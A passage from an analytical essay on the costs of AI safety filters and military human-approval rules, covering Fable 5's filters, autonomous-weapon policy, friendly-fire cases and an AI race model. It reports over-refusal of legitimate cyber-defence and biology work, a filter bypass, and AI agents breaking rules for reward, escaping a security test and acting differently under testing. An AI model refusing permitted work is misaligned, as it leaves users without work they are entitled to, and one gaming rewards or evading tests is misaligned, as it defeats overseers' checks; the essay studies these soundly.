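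At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but thought the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. A narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, and biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, but most questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

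*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI measured how the filters affected Fable 5's scores at launch. Vals AI first let the weaker model answer the blocked questions, then rescored the model with every block counted as a failure. The score on its overall index of economically useful tasks fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved the model from 2nd place to 94th.

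Such filters would barely affect an office that writes software and reports, but they would cripple a laboratory's work. A general claim that safeguards do or don't reduce capability is therefore nearly useless to someone deciding whether to remove one. The science result also shows that a fallback can preserve much of the capability a filter would otherwise remove, since the weaker model answered most of the blocked questions correctly.

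Fallbacks work less well on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, where a model carries out extended work by itself, the filters interrupted about 35 percent of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 percent on those the weaker model took over. The interrupted tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

### Refusals in cyber defence

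Security teams have a similar problem because they have to study attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned US competition. The three models tested refused 12.2 percent of the requests.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
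| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Anthropic's model refused 19.5 percent of the requests, OpenAI's 10.2 percent and Meta's open-weight model 6.6 percent. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

The models refused 21.8 percent of defenders' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7 percent. The higher refusal rate has some justification, because an attacker can type "I am authorised" as easily as a defender can. A model can't check such a claim from the text alone, which is the main reason for verified access, where the supplier checks a user's identity and purpose beforehand.

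The study probably overstates today's problem, at least for ordinary requests. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. But even a low refusal rate can matter when an autonomous agent is defending a network. A refusal can break one step of a long task, and the agent may not be able to rephrase the request and get help on the second attempt, as a student often can.

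Anthropic's policy has since become more favourable to defenders. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the company says its filters should allow malware analysis, incident response, log analysis and defensive firewall configuration. The filters still block penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own organisation to find weaknesses, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. They also block "a large fraction" of tasks that Anthropic considers low-risk, as a safety margin.

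The US government added to this burden in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on both versions of the model after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters. Their technique had led the model to find flaws that several less capable models could also find. Anthropic responded with a stricter filter, and it concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An American safeguard became more restrictive because officials feared that an adversary might use an American model, which is almost the reverse of the argument that adversaries require less constrained AI.

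### What filters and safety training cost to run

Filters also use computing power. In January 2025, Anthropic published a paper on constitutional classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and block. The filters added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, a second Anthropic paper described a design in which a light check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more computing. This design added about 1 percent to the computing needed and refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

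For a service that costs $100 million a year to run, the improvement cuts the extra spending from $24 million to $1 million. The figures come from a company with an interest in showing that safety costs little, but such a large improvement makes it hard to argue that filters must slow a model down much. The figures matter little to the dispute over Claude Gov, because its filter cannot block anything.

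Not every filter has such a low refusal rate. Fable 5 came out five months after the second paper, and its filters diverted about 8 percent of tasks on a set of ten tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Test questions contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic, and Anthropic had chosen a much wider safety margin. A developer can evidently make filters cheap to run and still set them to block many requests.

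Safety training can be quick. Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on eight powerful processors for DirectRefusal and 15 minutes for SafeChain. A frontier company's safety work is much larger, and much of the spending goes on people. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, who could have been improving the model instead. Supporters of the regulatory version of the argument are right that this delays progress, though nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

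### Measured and unmeasured costs

| Constraint | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training, crude methods | 7 to 31 points of average reasoning accuracy | Huang and colleagues |
| Safety training, newer methods | From a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 2.5 | Fu and colleagues |
| Safety training, effect on harmless requests | Refusals up from 4.7% to 22.3% | Sun and colleagues |
| Safeguards of public models, on military questions likely to provoke refusals | 33% to 98.5% unanswered | FitzGerald and colleagues |
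| Safeguards of 2024 models, on cyber-defence requests | 12.2% refused | Campbell and colleagues |
| Fable 5's filters at launch, counting blocks as failures | 0.2 points on a broad index, 37.6 on graduate science | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Real-time filters, computing | 23.7% extra in 2025, about 1% in 2026 | Anthropic's classifier papers |

This table omits the constraints at the centre of the military dispute. There appears to be no published measurement of how much a usage policy hinders a military customer. Any hindrance would come from planners' doubts about what the contract allowed, and nobody has counted the operations that those doubts delayed or changed.

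Human approval takes time, which matters most when an attack leaves only seconds to respond, but public evidence doesn't show how many engagements a force has lost while waiting for a person to decide. Testing before fielding also takes time. Officials can say how many weeks a test took, but they rarely find out what the untested system would have done wrong, which they would need to know to judge whether the test was worth the delay.

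The most surprising gap in the evidence is how often Claude Gov refuses requests. The studies of military and cyber-defence requests used public models, and the Centers for Disease Control had the commercial version. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on the fact that restrictions inside Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once, which could mean anything from twice in two years to twice a day. The department could find out by logging the requests the model refuses and asking officers which were legitimate.

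## Situations too fast for human approval

Premise 3 requires that the lost capability matter in a real confrontation. Its best examples are attacks that would be over before anyone could approve a response. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, offered two: a hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. Neither is a very hard case, because the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, already allows automatic defences. An attack drone that has lost contact with its operator is a harder case. Choosing targets in a city is also hard, but seldom because time is short.

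| Case | What has to be decided | Time | System | Constraint in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic missile | Which object is the warhead, and what to fire at it | 90 seconds | Interceptors, some in orbit | Supplier's usage policy |
| Drone swarm over a base | Which drone to shoot next | A second or so per drone | Radar and a laser | Supplier's usage policy |
| Jammed attack drone | Whether an object is a legitimate target | Varies, but nobody can answer | Small drone with a camera | Senior review under the directive |
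| Target in a city | Who someone is and what they intend | Usually minutes or more | Targeting software, armed aircraft | Human approval and rules of engagement |

### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

On a podcast in March 2026, Michael described a scenario in which China launches a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as saying that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to hit. He thought an automatic response would carry little risk because it would take place in space, against a weapon already in flight.

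Michael had in mind Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, part of which would shoot missiles down from orbit. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he said it was impractical to put people in space to see, target and hit a missile in the time available. AI might also distinguish warheads from decoys and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory.

This reasoning is sound within limits. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 150 kilometres in 90 seconds, and every second a person spends confirming the radar picture leaves less time to intercept it. But Michael also relied on the risk being low. The target is a machine, so a mistaken shot would probably only waste an interceptor. Where a mistake would be catastrophic, the department keeps a person in charge even when time is short. A senior defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical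 nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* said that a human remains part of every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and a president might have only minutes to decide.

Participants in the talks disagree about Anthropic's answer. An unnamed defence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Inquirer, that the question concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official said Dario Amodei replied that the department could call and the company would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

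Michael's account is closer to Anthropic's than the official's is. On the podcast, he recalled the company saying, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic wanted a call each time, which he said 20 people in the room could confirm, but that the company was open to automation in Golden Dome.

An exception that requires a phone call is useless when there are only 90 seconds to respond, while a standing exception avoids the delay, so it matters which account is right. In every account, though, Anthropic was willing to consider missile defence, and the dispute was about the form of the permission. The details of the threat also changed between accounts. An intercontinental missile from China takes about half an hour to arrive, so 90 seconds could only be one stage of the defence against it.

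Michael's better argument was that exceptions don't scale, because he couldn't predict everything a department of three million people might do with AI over the next 20 years. He is right if each exception covers a single scenario. But an exception can cover a whole category of attack, and the department wrote itself an exception like that.

### Automatic defences and Directive 3000.09

Armed forces have let machines fire at incoming weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at a missile without further orders once the crew has switched it to automatic. The Aegis system on warships and Patriot batteries on land have automatic modes too.

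Their crews can face the same deadline as in Michael's scenario. Suppose a missile flies five metres above the sea at 300 metres a second. A radar mounted 20 metres up first detects it over the horizon at about 28 kilometres, which leaves about 92 seconds. A person still decides, but earlier, by judging that an attack is likely and that nothing friendly is in the way. That judgment can be wrong, and automated defences have killed friendly aircrews.

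The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023) doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding.

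One exemption from this senior review is for weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon may select only equipment, not people, as targets, and an operator must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

A gun like Phalanx fits the exemption easily. Golden Dome may not, because the exemption is for "local defense" and a shield over a whole country is hard to call local. But if it doesn't fit, it only needs the senior review. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who conduct that review before development. In cases of urgent military need, he can also ask the deputy secretary to waive it.

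In 2016, Robert Work gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples of things too fast for people. Both are also compatible with the directive, which doesn't apply to cyber capabilities and exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. That exemption should include most jamming.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. In a letter that June, US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already objected that the 2023 version still allowed waivers and left key terms ambiguous, and Breaking Defense reported that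 it added no major new limits.

Anthropic and the department could have copied the words "time-critical or saturation attacks" into their contract. Michael might answer that the department can amend its own directive whenever it likes, but needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract. That is a fair objection, but it is about who decides, and it would apply equally if there were time for human approval.

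### A drone swarm over a sleeping base

In Michael's second scenario, hundreds of drones descend on a military base at night while soldiers sleep. He asked who could oppose a laser that shoots them down by itself. By his account, Anthropic granted an exception for this too. The directive's exemption fits the scenario almost exactly, since the targets are machines, the base has people on it, and the attackers are trying to overwhelm its defences.

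In a hypothetical attack, radar detects 200 drones three kilometres from a base, flying towards it at 30 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds, so an officer would have only half a second to approve each shot, which is too little time for anyone. The officer could instead make a single decision to switch on the whole defence. But if the base has one laser that needs two seconds to burn through a drone, it will destroy 50 and the other 150 will get through, even if no human has to approve anything. The base would need four lasers to stop them all.

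The department does have trouble getting such weapons to its bases. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the guidance he issued in November 2026 as an attempt to reform the historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones. Letting a laser fire without permission would not speed up its delivery.

A laser used near a town or an airport might also hit something other than its target. Michael told Pirate Wires that the department, the Federal Aviation Administration and other bodies already impose many restrictions and safety qualification tests. He argued that these make a supplier's own limits unnecessary, which is reasonable as long as Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board doesn't waive the department's rules.

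### An attack drone that loses its link

Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy than either of Michael's scenarios. When an enemy jams the radio link to an attack drone, the operator can't see what the drone sees or send it an order, so human approval is impossible even if there is plenty of time.

Under the 2023 directive, what the drone may do next depends on what the operator had chosen before the link failed.

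| Chosen before the link failed | What the drone does alone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | Steers into it | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| A particular formation of tanks | Picks one and attacks | Semi-autonomous, if the formation is still identifiable |
| Only an area and a model of tank | Searches for a match and attacks | Autonomous, needs senior review |

The second and third rows differ because the Department of Defense counts a particular formation, but not a type of vehicle, as a target that an operator has selected. In practice, this distinction can be hard to apply. If the chosen tanks drive behind a wood and some tanks emerge from the other side, the drone has to determine whether they are the same ones.

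The defensive exemption is little help for a drone searching for targets, because the drone is attacking and the exemption requires an operator who can intervene, which jamming prevents. The directive also requires that a weapon either end an engagement or get further instructions if it can't complete the engagement as its operator intended. A jammed drone can't get instructions, so it has to end the engagement, much like the weapon Work described in 2017.

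Abandoning a drone strike can mean losing both the drone and the chance to hit something that is killing soldiers. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Steckler (2026) says a drone able to navigate and decide for itself would be far less vulnerable to jamming. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed soldiers, officials and manufacturers.

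Ukraine has found partial remedies that keep a person in charge. Some units control drones through fibre-optic cables, which are immune to jamming but limit the drones' range. One company sells a $300 guidance module that keeps a drone on a target the pilot has selected. According to Steckler, every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one human pilot as of August 2026, and Ukraine had trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

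How much full autonomy adds depends on when the jamming starts. For example, an army might launch 100 drones and lose contact with 60. If pilots have already locked 45 of those on to targets, final guidance can still steer most of them there, and only 15 would have to select their own targets. If better jammers cut the link earlier, that number might rise to 50. This is probably the best argument for letting drones select their own targets, and it gets stronger as jamming improves.

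The drone would also have to choose its targets correctly. According to Steckler, the decisions that are still difficult for the available technology include telling a working vehicle from a wreck, a fighter from a civilian, and friend from foe. These distinctions are easier to make in an area that contains only enemy warships than on a road used by refugees. The department could therefore approve a drone for a certain kind of area, a limited time and a short list of targets, which would be a narrower change than dropping the review.

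Outsiders can't tell how much of an obstacle the review itself is. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A two-week review would be a small burden, but if it takes two years, an army that needs such drones has good reason to complain. Even then, a faster review would resolve that complaint.

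### Choosing targets in a city

Aircraft crews can wait a long time for permission to attack someone in a city, but the wait varies too much for human reaction time to explain it. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Most of the difference came from how permissive the rules of engagement were. A commander who wants faster clearance can change those rules and still leave the decision to a person. Crews acting in self-defence can already return fire without the usual targeting process.

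Some targets disappear quickly, such as a rocket team that fires from a courtyard and leaves within a minute. A machine might hit them before a person could approve the strike. But it would have to correctly identify the people in the courtyard as the rocket team, and a faster decision doesn't help with that.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger describes a mistake that speed did not cause. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded because the platoon had engaged the wrong location.

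Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But in a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He concludes that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment there, but his story can't prove that. A human with good information made the mistake, so a supporter of autonomy could cite the same incident. Settling the question would require testing people and machines on the same scenes and counting the errors of each.

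The US air campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how far AI can speed up targeting while people still approve the strikes. The military used Maven, targeting software made by Palantir. According to an official whom Steckler cites, image-recognition software raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck just over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so on those figures the speed of finding targets did not limit the campaign.

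Checking 5,000 targets a day at ten minutes each would take about 833 hours of work, or 104 eight-hour shifts. A headquarters can staff those shifts, process fewer targets or check each one less carefully. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics gave that warning. In that situation, human approval is too slow because of the pace one's own side has chosen, which may have nothing to do with an adversary.

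The directive is a weak safeguard against this because it applies only to weapons, and software that recommends targets may not count as a weapon. CSIS wants the department to treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

### Whether a language model belongs in these systems

Michael told these stories to explain why he needed different terms for Claude, a general language model. Claude would be an odd choice for steering an interceptor. That job requires software to turn sensor readings into a predicted path many times a second, which Phalanx did with 1970s electronics. A hypersonic missile would travel about eight kilometres while a language model spent five seconds reasoning about it. Picking out decoys and aiming a laser at a drone are also mainly jobs for specialised software trained on radar or infrared data.

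A jammed drone seems a better fit because it has to interpret a confusing scene, but a small drone can't carry much computing power. Steckler found that the best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on small devices than their laboratory versions do, and that reasoning models take far longer than a battle allows. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning were still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Large aircraft have room for better processors, and he expects them to have capable autonomy fairly soon.

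Language models are most useful for reading reports and comparing options, which is how the military used Claude in Maven. This work usually leaves time for a person to check the result, so it seldom justifies skipping human approval. The strongest case for skipping approval is in tasks that leave no time for a check, and Claude is mostly not suited to those.

Michael also said he needed a steady partner on autonomous weapons because "someday it'll be real", which is a sensible concern given how quickly models have improved. A future model might coordinate hundreds of interceptors better than any specialised program. Anthropic's objection about reliability could stop applying if models become reliable enough. The two sides could have agreed on tests that a model must pass before the prohibition lapsed.

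### What delays autonomous drones

Removing safety rules could make a large difference in a war if they were the main reason the United States has few autonomous drones. Steckler's study sorts the barriers to these drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Only testing and human oversight consist mainly of safety rules. Steckler doesn't estimate how much delay each group causes, so the study doesn't show how much of the delay is due to safety rules.

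Testing can take years. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013, about a year after the contract, but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019. Development continued throughout, so not all of that time was spent on testing. Ukraine cut its own testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Supporters of fewer constraints can fairly cite this, though most of the systems Ukraine approved were cheap, human-piloted drones that soldiers could stop using if they failed.

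Other delays had little to do with safety. In 2023, the Biden administration started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy, including slow contracting and a selection committee whose members may have lacked technical expertise. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost under $1,000. The Switchblade had also struggled against the kind of jamming seen in Ukraine because its early testing was too limited, so more testing might have made it more useful.

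Waivers can't fix manufacturing problems. One drone maker told reporters that building in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American weapons can't use Chinese components. Steckler expects shortages of batteries, rare earths and simple chips to persist even in a total war, while political and bureaucratic obstacles would shrink quickly. The US military can field a drone quickly when the design is simple. LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract in summer 2025, while Directive 3000.09 was in force.

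Steckler supports the argument on one important point, because he expects human oversight to be the tightest bottleneck for armed autonomous systems once they are in service. He would still keep that oversight, but would allow full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile aimed at a city. He also wants the Pentagon to modernise testing, which is difficult after it cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent in May 2025. If the remaining evaluators can't keep up, systems that still have to pass their tests will wait longer.

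The department's newest response to slow adoption is mostly organisational. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memorandum that sets deadlines for new robotics careers, talks with Congress about buying powers, and the choice of a commander. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

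## What the side that removes a constraint risks

Premise 4 requires the gain from removing a constraint to exceed the risk. The gain is the number of justified actions the constraint blocks, multiplied by the harm from losing each one. The risk is the number of failures that removal adds, multiplied by the harm from each failure. Hegseth ranked the risks of delay above those of imperfect alignment without estimating either.

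In a hypothetical campaign of 10,000 engagements, a rule requiring human approval blocks 20 attacks that would have been justified. Without the rule, the share of engagements that result in wrongful attacks, meaning those on civilians, allies or the force's own soldiers, rises by 0.5 percentage points, or 50 attacks. Dropping the rule is then worthwhile only if losing a justified attack does more than 2.5 times as much harm as making a wrongful one.

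In most wars, a blocked attack probably does less harm than a wrongful one. A blocked attack often means that a truck gets away and the force has to find it again the next day, while a wrongful one may kill a family. In a war for national survival, a blocked attack could mean that a missile hits a city or that the enemy overruns a brigade. If it does ten times as much harm as a wrongful attack, dropping the rule avoids 200 units of harm and risks only 50. Heavy jamming could also raise the number of blocked attacks. The table gives the break-even ratio, which is how many times worse a blocked attack must be than a wrongful one before dropping the rule reduces total harm.

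| Wrongful attacks added | If the rule blocks 20 justified attacks | If it blocks 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1 points) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 (0.5 points) | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 200 (2 points) | 10 | 1 |

So the same rule can be right in one war and wrong in another. Whether it is right also depends heavily on the system's failure rate, which is hard to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's rate of wrongful attacks is below 0.5 percent, testers would need about 600 realistic trials with no wrongful attacks. Software failures also tend to cluster, because a flaw in a program is present in every copy, while tired gunners make different mistakes on different days. An average of 50 wrongful attacks per campaign could therefore mean none in most campaigns and several hundred in one.

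Removing a constraint could also lead to fewer failures. People make wrongful attacks too, and if a machine makes fewer, removing the person reduces harm, so there is no trade-off.

### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

Some failures kill the people the weapon is supposed to protect. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have shown its operators more of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide,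 and their training had not covered false alarms well.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the identification equipment and the way the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also cited the scale of the operation. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

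The Tornado case is a problem for relying on human approval, because a person did decide to fire. That person had a minute to decide, a machine's warning that a missile was coming, and no information about the wider situation.

Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war. In 1991, a single Iraqi missile had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The three deaths from friendly fire were terrible, but the batteries may well have saved more people than they killed. Better transponders and narrower criteria would have prevented much of the harm without giving up the defence. The case therefore supports both automatic defences and more careful testing of them.

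The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake in July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators later blamed overwhelmed personnel. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, told their captain that it was a fighter descending towards them.

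This is good evidence for people who want machines to make such decisions, since the machine's data was correct and the people got the facts wrong. It doesn't show that Aegis would not have shot down the airliner if left to act alone. Aegis had the aircraft's height and course, but somebody would have had to program it to treat a climbing aircraft with a civilian code as harmless. If it had instead been programmed to fire at anything that approached and ignored warnings, it would have killed the same passengers.

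### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. At least one American missile struck it, according to the Associated Press (2026). An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children, while Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives more than 170, most of them students. By late November the Pentagon hadn't released the findings of its investigation, so almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous sources.

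AI was certainly used in the wider campaign. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through the Maven targeting software to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as creating a target.

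Nobody has established that Maven or Claude put the school on the target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blame human analysts. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, a fixed site that the military probably put on its list long before the war, when it mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI could have caught the mistake, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But the article came out less than three weeks after the strike, and O'Connor, writing in November, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that officials have since given to the press.

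Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the targeting data might be out of date, and later reports describe more precisely what went wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting platform had built-in alerts.

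If CNN's sources are right, the constraint that failed was an internal check that the people responsible for it chose to skip. The delay from checking is unusually easy to weigh against the risk of skipping the check here, because the compound in Minab couldn't move. Comparing a recent photograph with an old one would have taken hours at most, and the strike could have waited. A planner could object that surprise matters on the first day and that each of a thousand targets needs its own check, but that is a reason to strike the best-verified targets first.

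Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the strike as these sources describe it, and human approval apparently didn't either. Approval does little good when the approver sees the same outdated file as everyone else. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures will make the same errors faster. Michigan Public noted that Hegseth had drastically cut back the office Congress created to prevent such accidents.

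The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence. If so, the command responded by adding both a constraint and more AI, which fits Albergotti's view that software could have found the school.

The campaign also gives some idea of what faster targeting achieved. By July, O'Connor reports, the commander had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Wars fail for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that faster targeting was useless. But a force running out of targets loses little by spending another day checking each one.

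### How reliable current systems are

Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, showing that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are too old to describe what the software can do now, but evaluating premise 4 requires figures like these, which compare a machine with people and good conditions with bad ones.

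Even a current accuracy figure can combine missed targets with false ones. Missing a camouflaged tank wastes a drone, but mistaking a tractor for a tank kills a farmer. Developers can change how readily the system labels something a target, which usually reduces one error and increases the other. A force therefore needs both error rates, measured at the setting it will use.

Language models fail in a different way, by making things up. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens test, on which leading models invented answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that don't exist. The test dates from 2025, and summarising documents a model is given is easier than answering from memory. The wide variation between tasks is still a good reason to test a model on the job it will do.

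They also worry about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine recommends. A fluent recommendation with exact coordinates and a priority ranking looks like a careful analyst's work, whether or not it is right. This weakens human approval as a safeguard, in the same way that the Patriot crews' trust in their software did. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried testing can cancel its own gains, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has identified how it fails, and then work around it. In May the department increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

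AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do things that nobody asked for. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that some AIs knowingly break rules when doing so earns a higher reward, the score that training teaches them to pursue. Their examples include the OpenAI models that escaped a security test in July and hacked Hugging Face. Advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently.

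If a system acts more carefully whenever it recognises a trial, 600 clean trials are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Such behaviour also makes some constraints more valuable than their everyday record suggests, because an approval rule or a filter can seem a pure nuisance until the model misbehaves. These incidents involved software agents, not weapons, so they don't provide a failure rate that a commander could use when deciding whether to remove a constraint. They are a reason to widen the estimate of added failures, and a force that couldn't withstand the upper end of that range should keep the constraint.

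### The race model

The comparison so far covers only one side's decision. If its rival reasons the same way, each time one side removes a constraint, the other has a new reason to remove one too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this process for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

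A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own.

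Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, not even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely by *d*, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

*s × e / µ = 1 / n*, so *s = µ / (e × n)*

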